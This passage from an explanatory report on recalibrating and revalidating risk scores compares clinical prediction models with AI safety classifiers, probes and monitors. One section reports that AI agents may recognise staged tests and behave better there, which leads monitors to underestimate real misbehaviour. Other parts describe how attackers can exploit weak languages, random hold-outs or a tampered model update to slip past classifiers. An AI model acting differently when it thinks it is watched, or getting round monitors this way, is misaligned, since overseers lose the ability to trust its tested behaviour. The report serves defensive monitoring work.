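If recalibration waits until researchers find the cause, patients keep getting wrong predictions in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves describe a heart attack model whose predictions are 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk is told the risk is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. Refitting the intercept would correct that immediately, whatever the cause. In Schnellinger and colleagues' data, routine recalibration without causal analysis gave better predictions than doing nothing. Swaminathan and colleagues say they do not oppose recalibration as such. They accept that time and data are limited, and that a partial understanding of the cause can be enough to act on.

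The two-hospital example is also a weaker argument against recalibration than it seems. When Hospital B is the outlier, Model X* is still right for Hospital B and does harm only if other hospitals adopt it. The last case is more serious because the correction harms the hospital that made it. The COVID-19 model failed in the same way, since its new intercept fitted conditions that were about to end. A reasonable compromise is to make a small, reversible correction where the error was found, give it an expiry date, and look for the cause in the meantime.

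### When a guard's flag rate doubles

Return to the guard that flags 1,090 of every million requests, 90 of them correctly. One week it flags 2,180. The operator could raise the threshold until the flag rate is back to normal, which would be the equivalent of reflexive recalibration. Whether that is right depends on the cause, and labelling 300 randomly chosen flags gives a first indication:

| Cause | Harmful requests among 2,180 flags | Share correct | Expected among 300 labelled flags |
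| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new product brings harmless requests that look suspicious | 90 | 4% | 12 |
| A policy change adds a category that is as common and as well detected as the old ones | 180 | 8% | 25 |
| A wave of attacks of a familiar kind | 1,180 | 54% | 162 |

At 30 seconds each, the labels take two and a half hours. That is much faster than most medical investigations, so a guard model's operator can more easily find the cause and still act quickly. The sample would clearly identify the attack. It would distinguish the other two causes less reliably, because chance variation can hide the difference between counts of 12 and 25, but the operator can also check when the product or policy changed.

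If false alarms rise after a new product launches, the operator should compare flag rates by product. If the old product's rate is unchanged, raising the threshold everywhere would miss more attacks there to fix a problem only the new product has. A separate threshold or intercept for the new product avoids this. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap too much within the new product, the guard needs training data from it. The operator should also check what about the product causes the false alarms. If the cause is pasted code, for example, the correction should apply to pasted code in every product, including future ones.

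During an attack, raising the threshold is the wrong response. It would let through at least 90 more harmful requests per million, and about 590 if the scores don't separate harmful from harmless requests within the flagged group. If the guard still catches 90% of harmful requests, their number has risen from 100 to about 1,300 per million, which multiplies the odds of harm at every score by 13. If missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the old scores should fall from about 2% to 0.15%, then return to 2% when the attack ends.

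That calculation assumes the new attacks resemble the old ones. If the new attacks all use one template, only requests that match the template have become more dangerous, and lowering the threshold would mostly catch harmless requests. Adding a detector for the template as a new input would be more precise.

Lowering the threshold also requires someone to deal with the extra flags. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled human reviewers who tire as their workload grows. At each of three levels of capacity, the least danger got through when the guard sent reviewers only some of the cases. If the guard's flags go to reviewers, the operator may need to add reviewers, or automatically block the cases with the highest scores, before lowering the threshold.

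If the flag rate doubles after a policy change, either the guard takes the policy as input, or someone also replaced the guard or moved the threshold. Recalibration has to use cases relabelled under the new rules, because old labels would fit the scores to the old policy. If 8% of flags are correct under the new rules, the same share as before, the scores may need no correction, and the extra flags are what the new policy requires. If the guard misses most of the new category, changing the threshold or intercept won't fix that. The guard needs examples of what the policy now bans.

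## How does acting on a score distort the data used to check it?

Recalibration compares a score's predictions with later outcomes. If people acted on the predictions, some of those outcomes are effects of the score, and an update that treats these effects as prediction errors can do harm.

### Scores that prevent what they predict

Suppose a score correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a heart attack. Doctors treat everyone above 30%, and treatment halves the risk, so 20 of the patients have a heart attack instead of 40. The O:E ratio is 0.5, and the score looks twice too high. An analyst who refits it to these outcomes lowers the scores of such patients to 20%. They are now below the threshold, so nobody treats them. If the analyst refits the score every year to the latest outcomes, and 100 similar patients arrive each year, the score alternates:

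| Year | Score | Treated? | Heart attacks | O:E ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 | 2.0 |

Refitting leads to an average of 30 heart attacks a year, compared with 20 if the analyst had left the score alone.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models can become victims of their own success in this way. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that a model can have the same fault from the start. If doctors were already treating high-risk patients when the data were collected, the model's predictions mix the patients' risk with the effect of treatment, and it may class high-risk patients as low risk.

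Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what repeated refitting does in general. Let h(s) be the risk that results when doctors respond to a score s. If each new version perfectly predicts the outcomes that occurred under the old one, then

new score = h(old score).

Suppose each update sets the score to the risk observed when doctors used the previous score. Higher scores bring more treatment, so the observed risk h(s) falls as the score s rises, and exactly one score correctly predicts the result of its own use. If h falls by one point or more per point of score at that value, the updates end up alternating between two scores, unless they start at exactly the correct one. If h falls more slowly, they can settle. For example, if h(s) = 0.4 − 0.5s and the first score is 40%, the next scores are 20%, 30%, 25% and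 27.5%, and they approach 26.7%.

At 26.7% the score is perfectly calibrated, but about 27 of the 100 patients have a heart attack, compared with 20 under the original score. The original score also led to more treatment, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But Liley and colleagues give a counterexample in which the score that the updates settle on prevents fewer events than is possible for a given budget.

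Refitting can also distort the weight of a single predictor. In one of their examples, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If an analyst then fits a new score using data on who was taking the drug before doctors stopped it and who was admitted afterwards, the new score underestimates the drug's danger. Van Calster and colleagues note that the inputs may change too, because doctors may measure predictors better once a model uses them.

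I.M. Matters (2023) describes a simulation of these effects based on 130,000 critical care admissions. A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after being retrained once on data that its own use had changed. According to HealthDay, the researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths it correctly flagged, at 90%. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for acute kidney injury.

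More frequent monitoring doesn't solve the problem. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing a model continuously on new patients and feeding the results back into it. But a system that recalibrates after every alarm, like the one that monitored the three surgical models, can't distinguish successful treatment from drift. When treatment worked, it would lower the scores as a yearly update would, only sooner.

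### Scores that cause what they predict

Acting on a score can also make its predictions come true. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who should live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it would have helped. Here is the example with invented figures and 100 patients in each group:

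| Policy | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's ranking of patients becomes more accurate, because the patients harmed were those it had already predicted would die.

The model's calibration gets worse, since it predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But a routine refit would lower the prediction to 20%, which makes treatment look even more futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with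 at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one don't receive ECMO and die, so the recalibrated model predicts 0% survival.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider doctors who previously treated everyone or no one and now treat according to a model. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, none of the changes in treatment affected outcomes. The AUROC is also hard to interpret. In their simplest case, where doctors start treating high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, a fall in the AUROC means the model is helping and a rise means it is doing harm.

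### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Treatment can prevent a heart attack and so change the recorded outcome, but blocking a request for a nerve agent recipe doesn't change what the request says. If the policy defines harm by the request's content, the correct label stays the same, and a reviewer can read the stored request later. The calibration result therefore doesn't apply to a guard that classifies prompts. Such a guard can be calibrated before and after deployment and still stop a lot of harm.

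Safety classifiers have the same problem as medical scores when the label depends on what happens after the classifier acts. ProbGuard predicts whether a finished reply will be unsafe, but if a system stops the reply, there is no finished reply to label. Similarly, if a monitor interrupts an agent that is about to delete files, we can't tell whether the agent would have asked for permission first. Scores that predict account misuse are the most similar to medical scores, because suspending an account can prevent the misuse. Some prompts are also ambiguous. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may come from a nurse or from someone in danger, and the rest of the conversation may be the only evidence of which.

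### What blocking does to the data

Blocking can determine which cases get labeled, even when it doesn't change the labels themselves. If a team reviews only the requests its classifier flags, its records will look the same whether the classifier has missed 10 harmful requests or 1,000.

Refitting the classifier to these selective labels would make things worse. In the earlier example of a million requests, 8% of the flagged requests are harmful, about 800 times the true base rate. The weights from the earlier audit example can't correct this because they require every request to have some chance of review, and the requests that passed had none.

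When a system runs several classifiers in sequence, each one changes the data that the next one receives. If a prompt classifier blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests, a classifier that checks replies receives only the replies to the other ten. If the second classifier was calibrated on unfiltered traffic and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the odds of harm it assigns will be about ten times too high. An operator could correct this by refitting the intercept, but if someone later loosens the first classifier, the second will underestimate risk.

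Users also respond to being blocked. Suppose 100 people each want something harmful, the classifier catches 90% of attempts, and anyone it blocks rephrases the request and tries again, up to five attempts in all. If every attempt has the same chance of success, 41 people eventually succeed. The 100 people send about 410 harmful requests in total, so the base rate roughly quadruples although the number of people has not changed. The false negative rate is 10% per request but 41% per person.

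People with harmless requests may leave instead. In the earlier example of a guard that flags harmless security questions more often than other harmless requests, the overall false positive rate rose to 0.59%. If half of the people asking those questions then stop using the product, the rate falls to about 0.36%, which the operator might mistake for an improvement.

Banning accounts removes even more information. Suppose a score gives each of 100 accounts a 40% chance of misuse in the next month, and the operator bans them all. If the operator records them as having no misuse, their warning signs will look harmless, like the drug in Liley and colleagues' example. If the operator leaves them out, the next model has few examples of those signs to learn from. Some of the owners may also return with new accounts, which have no history.

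A classifier retrained on its own verdicts can reinforce its errors, much as the ECMO model did. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 300 of every 1,000 harmless questions about medicine doses. If the operator stores the verdicts as labels, the next version learns that those 300 are harmful, and a test against the same labels shows no false alarms. Piet and colleagues' self-training carries the same risk when a new kind of attack appears. Human reviewers may repeat some of a classifier's errors if they can see its score, so they should label cases without seeing it.

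### Recovering what is missing

Reviewing random samples of both passed and blocked requests solves the problem of selective labels for prompts. It exposes nobody to extra risk, because the system has already acted on every request in the sample. The main drawbacks are the labour, especially for passed requests when harm is rare, and the loss of privacy when reviewers read many harmless conversations.

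Random review can't reveal a reply that the system never produced. Unlike doctors, who can't rerun a patient's case without the treatment, safety teams can run a blocked request through the guarded model in isolation and judge the reply without sending it to anyone. ProbGuard used a similar method to set its target values. An operator that does this has to store harmful text securely, and it still can't know what the user would have written next. Testing an agent this way also requires simulated tools and files.

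Another option is a silent trial, which *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes as running a model in the live system without showing users its predictions. The length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A silent classifier can't affect its own test data, but it also doesn't protect anyone, so this method suits a new version that runs beside an active classifier. The active classifier still affects the traffic, and the trial can't show how users will respond once the new version starts blocking them.

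Operators should also record each intervention, along with the score, the threshold and the classifier version. Suppose doctors treated only 60 of the 100 patients in the first example, chosen at random. If the score is correct, we should expect 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.4 = 28 heart attacks. If 28 occur, the score is right, even though comparing that with the predicted 40 gives an O:E ratio of 0.7. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because when they follow them closely, poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success. Tracking interventions is easier in a safety system, where software carries out most of them and can log them exactly.

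### Estimating the untreated risk

Doctors don't choose which patients to treat at random, however. Sperrin and colleagues therefore argue that analysts should use causal methods to estimate what would happen to each patient without treatment, rather than only adding treatments to the model as extra inputs.

One such method, inverse probability weighting, uses the same idea as the audit weights. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients are severely ill, with an untreated risk of 60%, and 50 are mildly ill, with a risk of 20%. Doctors treat 40 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones:

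| | Untreated patients | Heart attacks among them | Chance of going untreated | Weight | Weighted heart attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 10 | 6 | 20% | 5 | 30 |
| Mild | 40 | 8 | 80% | 1.25 | 10 |

Without weights, the untreated patients appear to have a risk of 14 in 50, or 28%. Weighting gives the correct estimate of 40 in 100, or 40%.

The method works only if the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold. Each kind of patient must also have had some chance of going untreated. A safety system that blocks every case above a fixed threshold breaks this second condition completely. An operator can compare accounts just above and just below the threshold, but will learn little about the accounts with the highest scores.

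### Letting harmful requests through

Liley and colleagues propose solving this by keeping a random hold-out group for whom nobody calculates the score. The outcomes in this group show the risk without score-guided treatment, but its members miss any benefit of the score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares patients' outcomes, which directly measures whether the model helps. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

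For a safety classifier, a hold-out means letting some requests through unchecked. If a service receives 10 million requests a month, 1,000 of them harmful, a 1% hold-out contains about ten harmful requests a month. Collecting 100 harmful requests takes about ten months, and the classifier would otherwise have stopped about 90 of them.

Letting through a random share of the requests a classifier would block may be acceptable for spam or mild insults, but not for help with biological weapons. A single success could kill many people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, and no later correction could undo it. Medical trials are usually justified by real doubt about which treatment is better, but there is no such doubt about whether to answer a clear request for a weapon. Attackers could also exploit this random hold-out. If the system lets through 1% of requests at random, someone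 who sends the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Assigning whole accounts to the hold-out would make this harder, but attackers can open many accounts.

In these domains the experiment would also add little, because an expert can usually recognise a harmful request by reading it, and the operator can test the model's reply in isolation. Randomisation is more useful for learning how an intervention affects people. An operator that doesn't know how best to respond to signs of self-harm could, with ethical review, compare two protective responses rather than a protective response with none.

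### When the guarded model reacts to a test

Developers often check monitors for AI agents in staged situations that give the agent a chance to misbehave. If the agent detects that a situation is staged, it may behave differently there than it does in use. Heart-risk scores don't have this problem, because validating a score doesn't change how patients' hearts behave.

The UK AI Security Institute raised this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

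A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's own audit, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), provides more direct evidence. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

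If an agent behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a monitor calibrated on tests will underestimate the risk in real use. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of tempting situations when it thinks they are real, but in only 1% when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in 1.4% of all tests. A monitor calibrated on those tests would predict a rate of 1.4% in real use, where the true rate is 5%, so its O:E ratio would be about 3.6. If the agent instead misbehaved more in tests because it assumed that nothing was at stake, the monitor would overestimate the risk.

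An operator could use a new intercept to correct for a difference in how often misbehaviour occurs in tests and in use, but the misbehaviour may also look different. If a probe's harmful examples come from staged tests and its harmless ones from ordinary traffic, it may learn to detect signs that the model has recognised a test rather than misbehaviour itself, much as the hip fracture network relied on the scanner. Such a probe could perform almost perfectly on new staged tests and miss the same behaviour in real use. To check, developers can add harmless staged tests and see whether the probe flags them. They can also test it on confirmed incidents from real use, though these are likely to be few.

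## When should a classifier be revalidated, and what test should it pass?

Revalidation means retesting a deployed classifier on current data from the setting where it is used. An operator can do this on fixed dates, after an alarm, or after any event that could affect the classifier, such as an update to the model it guards.

### Calendar, alarm or event

QRISK is a British score for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its second version appeared in 2008, and its developers then recalibrated it every year on the latest general practice records. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) give two reasons in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*. The population changes, for example in how many people smoke and how many develop the disease. The records also improve, and linking them to hospital data revealed more cases.

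A risk score with no revalidation schedule can go uncorrected for years. German doctors had risk charts for fatal cardiovascular disease based on data from 1998 and 1999. *Predicting 10-Year Risk of Fatal Cardiovascular Disease in Germany* describes an update with mortality figures from 2012. The update lowered the average estimated risk by 29% and halved the share of people rated as high-risk.

But even a yearly schedule leaves gaps. Jenkins and colleagues note that QRISK can drift between updates and that nobody knows how often it should be updated. If a change happens at a random point in the year, the next yearly test is six months away on average. That delay may be acceptable for a heart disease risk score, but AI models change much faster. The AI company xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System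 Card* (2026) within eight months.

An operator can decide how often to revalidate a classifier based on how fast it has drifted in the past. Piet and colleagues' unchanged jailbreak detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, a rise of about 0.6 percentage points a month. At that rate, a team that can tolerate a rise of two percentage points in missed jailbreaks would have to test about every three months.

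Alarms save work when nothing is changing, but they come only after a change has reached users, and some changes cause no alarm. Sandoval and Topcu record the mix of traffic when an alarm goes off and test the repaired system on that mix, because a repair that works on last month's traffic may fail on this month's.

The operator usually knows about events such as a model update beforehand and can finish the test before any user is affected. The three approaches therefore work best in combination, with tests before release for planned events, soon after any alarm, and on a regular schedule to limit how long an unplanned change can go unnoticed.

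### Events that should trigger a test

| Event | Why the old results may no longer hold |
| --- | --- |
| New version of the guarded model | A probe reads different activations, and a guard model reads replies in a different style |
| New classifier version | The same score can stand for a different risk, so old thresholds may flag too much or too little |
| Policy change | Some requests become harmful or harmless while their scores stay the same |
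| New language | The classifier may never have learned to separate safe from unsafe requests in it |
| New product | The base rate and the mix of harmless requests are different |
| Longer inputs | Averaging can hide a short harmful passage, and long harmless texts give more chances for a false alarm |
| New class of attack | Earlier tests contained no examples of it |

Some technical changes don't need the full test. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on a different type of graphics chip, its activations changed slightly at nearly every layer, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. In Duan's tests, quantisation rarely damaged the probes. Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after fine-tuning, starting with those predicted to be most likely to fail.

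For small changes, a quick check may be enough. Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts on the updated model and used the average and spread of the scores to estimate how many would now cross the threshold. Across 156 tests, this check caught 92% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with only 2% for a check based on AUROC, and it cleared 90% of the other cases.

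The quick check uses no harmful prompts, so it can't measure missed attacks. In another experiment, Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update. The attacker reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering either check. Comparing detection on 47–99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the attack, but Shire and Kim designed this comparison after seeing the attack's results. Even a quick check should therefore include some harmful prompts from every category.

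A classifier that retrains itself every week produces new versions too quickly to test each one fully. Jenkins and colleagues suggest validating the whole updating system instead. The system scores each new case before receiving its label, so every case serves as a test before it becomes training data.

### Designing the test

The test data should be recent, and the classifier must not have trained on them. Overlap is easy to miss when everyone uses the same public datasets. Before fine-tuning a model on two such datasets, Shire and Kim had to remove 7,598 examples from one and 2,243 from the other because those prompts also appeared in the data they had set aside for their probes. Near-copies cause the same problem, so all variants of one jailbreak template should go into the same set.

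The team also needs separate data for choosing the threshold and for the test, because otherwise the test result is partly luck. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Another of the 100 versions often did much better on the test data. If they had chosen by test results, they would have reported that version's error, but its error on new data might have been higher.

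Results should be reported separately for each setting. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes had a pooled error of 3.5%, slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 3.7%, but it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. Its pooled error was low because that figure gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, and the probe raised few of them.

Separate results for each setting show how well a classifier performs in the settings already in the data. To estimate how well it will perform in a new one, developers can use internal–external cross-validation. They train the classifier on all settings but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every setting. They then train the final classifier on all of them. Elayan and colleagues' tests on London and the North East worked this way.

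Suppose a team does this with five languages, and the probe misses 6%, 7%, 10%, 11% and 31% of harmful requests in the language left out. To get a prediction interval for a sixth language, the team converts these rates to log-odds and calculates

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where k is the number of languages, s is the standard deviation of the k values, and t is 2.78 for five languages. Converted back to percentages, the interval runs from about 1% to 56%. Five languages are far too few to predict the sixth, so the team has to test it directly.

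When a model has been tested in many settings, the prediction interval for its performance in a new one mostly reflects real differences between settings. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested QRISK3 at 328 general practices that had not contributed to its development. For women, the average c-statistic was 0.874, with a confidence interval of 0.869 to 0.880, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.79 to 0.96. Even the prediction interval may be too narrow for a practice elsewhere, because all 328 used the same computer system and their data came from the same years as the development data.

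### Running the new version silently

Before switching to a new version, the operator can run it silently beside the old one. Comparing flag rates is not enough, because two versions can flag the same share of cases but not the same cases. When Hippisley-Cox and colleagues compared QRISK2 with a version of QRISK3, both put 17.2% of patients above the 10% threshold for high risk, but 10,948 patients were above it only under QRISK2 and 11,554 only under QRISK3.

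The requests on which the old and new versions disagree are the most useful ones to label. If the new version catches 40 harmful requests that the old one misses, and the old one catches 30 that the new one misses, the new one catches 10 more overall. Reviewers can work this out without searching the rest of the traffic for harm. But they learn nothing about harmful requests that both versions miss, so silent running doesn't replace a test on known harmful prompts.

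Silent running takes more compute when the guarded model is changing too, because a probe for the new model needs that model's activations, and the operator has to run the new model on copies of live requests to get them. In longer conversations, the copies also contain the old model's replies, and users might have responded differently to the new model's replies.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

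A team should set its limits before the test, because afterward it can easily find a reason to accept the results. In the QRISK3 test, the average predicted risk for women was 4.7% and the observed risk was 5.8%, an O:E ratio of 1.23. For men the ratio was 1.17. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues called the scores well calibrated because predicted and observed risks were close within each tenth of predicted risk. QRISK3 would have passed a limit of 1.25 and failed a limit of 1.1, and either limit is defensible.

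The operator can derive each limit from its purpose:

- **False negatives:** each category of harm needs its own maximum, because missing a request for a biological weapon is much worse than missing a fraudulent email.
- **False positives:** the limit depends on how many flags people can review. At 10 million requests a month, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 10,000 false alarms, or about 83 hours of reading at 30 seconds each.
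- **Calibration:** the tolerance depends on the decision. If the system acts at a predicted risk of 2% and the O:E ratio is 0.8, it really acts at 1.6%. Few operators know their costs precisely enough for that to matter. With a ratio of 0.1 it would act at 0.2%, and most of its interventions could do more harm than good.

The whole confidence interval for a classifier's miss rate should fall below the allowed limit. If a classifier misses three of 60 harmful prompts, its estimated miss rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%, so the test can't show that the true rate is below 10%.

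A revalidation test needs a fixed limit, as well as any limit relative to the previous version, to stop small losses from adding up. Sandoval and Topcu compare each repair with the system's performance before the drift and accept losses within tolerances set in advance. If a team compared each new version only with the last one and allowed detection to fall by up to five percentage points, five updates that each lost four points would all pass, and detection would fall by 20 points in total.

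The criteria also have to measure what the system does at its threshold. Duan repaired probes by mapping the updated model's activations back to the old model's, and counted a repair as successful if it recovered enough of the AUROC. By that standard, all 111 repairs worked. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method. Both preserved the AUROC, but the false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests of one version and in 13 of 27 tests of the other.

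Finally, the operator needs rules for going back to an earlier version and for suspending a classifier. An old probe fits only the old version of the model it guards, so the operator has to keep both and restore them together. If a classifier raises too many false alarms, the operator can stop it from blocking and send its flags to reviewers. If it misses too much severe harm, the operator should suspend the feature it guards or replace it with a stricter classifier, because suspending the classifier alone would leave even less protection.

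### A worked example

Suppose a provider is about to upgrade a model guarded by a probe that detects misuse. All the figures here are invented. Before testing, the team sets limits that the whole 95% confidence interval must meet:

| Measure | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Biological weapons requests missed | 5% |
| Cyberattack requests missed | 10% |
| Fraud requests missed | 15% |
| Harmful requests missed in any one language | 15% |
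| Harmless requests flagged, overall and in any one language | 0.2% |
| O:E ratio among flagged requests | 0.67 to 1.5 |

The team also decides what it will do if a test fails. If one language fails, conversations in that language stay on the old model with the old probe. If two languages fail, or the biological weapons limit isn't met, the team delays the whole upgrade.

The team collects 50,000 recent harmless prompts to set the threshold. For the test, it collects another 100,000 harmless prompts (20,000 in each of five languages) and 2,400 harmful ones. The harmful prompts come from random audits and from people hired to attack the system, not from requests the old probe flagged.

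On the new model, the old threshold flags 0.9% of the harmless prompts in the first set, up from 0.1%. The team raises the threshold to bring the rate back to 0.1%. In Shire and Kim's experiments, resetting the threshold in this way brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its target. The team then runs the test:

| Group | Harmful prompts | Missed | Miss rate (95% confidence interval) | Result |
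| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2,400 | 168 | 7.0% (6.0% to 8.1%) | No separate limit |
| Biological weapons | 600 | 15 | 2.5% (1.5% to 4.1%) | Pass |
| Cyberattacks | 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% (5.8% to 9.0%) | Pass |
| Fraud | 800 | 81 | 10.1% (8.2% to 12.4%) | Pass |
| English | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% (3.4% to 6.0%) | Pass |
| Spanish | 400 | 21 | 5.3% (3.5% to 7.9%) | Pass |
| Hindi | 400 | 26 | 6.5% (4.5% to 9.4%) | Pass |
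| Arabic | 400 | 28 | 7.0% (4.9% to 9.9%) | Pass |
| Swahili | 200 | 48 | 24.0% (18.6% to 30.4%) | Fail |

The probe flags 0.11% of the harmless prompts overall (0.09% to 0.13%), and every language is within the limit. The team would have approved the upgrade if it had seen only pooled results or results by category.

A classifier's weakness in Swahili matters even if Swahili makes up only 1% of traffic, because attackers can choose the language in which the classifier is weakest. Anyone with a translation tool can write in Swahili, so any harmful request the model might receive could exploit the weakness. Hospital risk scores don't have this problem, since patients don't choose a hospital because its risk score is wrong.

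Following its rule, the team does not upgrade the classifier for Swahili yet. In this example, it also chooses to delay the upgrade for the other languages until the repair is ready, because the repair should take only two weeks. Waiting avoids relying on a language detector that attackers might fool with text that mixes languages.

Swahili has both the highest miss rate and the lowest false positive rate, which suggests that the upgrade lowered the scores of all Swahili prompts. The team first tries a separate threshold for Swahili. On new data, a threshold that catches 90% of harmful Swahili prompts also flags 1.5% of harmless ones, far above the limit, so the probe has also become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. The team retrains the probe with 300 new harmful Swahili prompts and tests it on 300 others. It misses 21, or 7.0% (4.6% to 10.5%), which passes. Because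 the retrained probe is a new classifier version, the team resets the threshold and repeats the other tests, which the probe also passes.

The new model and probe then run silently on copies of 2 million live requests. The old probe flags 2,200 and the new one 2,300, with 1,900 in common. Reviewers read all 2,600 flagged requests in about 22 hours. Of the 300 that only the old probe flagged, 32 are harmful, compared with 38 of the 400 that only the new one flagged. The new probe therefore catches six more harmful requests, but the 95% interval runs from ten fewer to 22 more, so the two may be equally good at catching them. The new probe also raises 94 more false alarms.

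In total, 186 of the new probe's flags are correct, while its probabilities predicted 205. The O:E ratio of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.04) is within the tolerance, so the team approves the switch. The team keeps the old model and probe ready for a month and will restore both if someone finds a way to get biological weapons requests past the new probe that the team can't block within a day.

### What developers publish

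Developers publish much less than this about their own classifiers. Kramár and colleagues give the most detail, reporting separate error rates for nine kinds of test data. But their main results are for one guarded model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so those results can't show how the error rates change when Google updates the model.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That figure is an upper limit on false alarms, since some of the refusals were presumably correct. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, but it doesn't give a false negative rate, because an attack that got detailed answers to seven questions would not count as a success.

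A security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, prompted OpenAI to test whether its production safeguards would have prevented it. OpenAI concluded that they would have, then strengthened them for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also compares the model with its predecessor on difficult requests from production and from human attackers. That comparison measures the models' responses, not the error rates of the classifiers around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, and one entry clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI constructed after training. The same information would be useful for classifier tests.

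xAI's cards show why it matters to repeat the same measurements at every release. With Grok 4.1, xAI introduced a new input filter and reported the share of prohibited requests it missed:

| Requests | Missed | Missed with prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

The card omits the filter's false positive rate, the number of test prompts, confidence intervals and results by language. The 0% is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. By the rule of three, no misses in 50 prompts would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 6%, and no misses in 1,000 with one as high as about 0.3%. xAI also uses filters for self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but the card has no error rates for them.

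Five months later, xAI gave no error rates for the filter in the Grok 4.20 card. It repeated that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted biology and chemistry, but didn't say whether the filter had changed or been retested. Readers therefore can't compare the filter's error rates with earlier ones, although they can for the model itself on some tests that xAI repeated. The model's failure rate on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents, rose from 14% for Grok 4.1's reasoning version to 30% for Grok 4.20.

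The Grok 4.1 card also corrects a mistake. xAI had meant to test in six languages whether its models refuse harmful requests, but the results in earlier cards came only from the English prompts. In the corrected test, Grok 4.1's reasoning version answered 7% of harmful requests, averaged over the six languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate could be 7% in every language, or 42% in one and zero in the other five.

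## What do existing rules on revalidating risk scores require?

Regulators of medical devices, prisons and banks have already decided who retests a risk score, how often, and what happens if it fails. The European Union has done the same for some AI systems. Of these four sets of rules, only the one for American federal prisons sets a fixed interval and requires publication, so it provides most of the evidence on what required revalidation achieves.

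### Medical devices: permission to update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device can require a new application. That is impractical for software that its maker wants to retrain regularly. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a predetermined change control plan lets the maker get a set of future modifications approved in advance instead of seeking a separate authorization for each one. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

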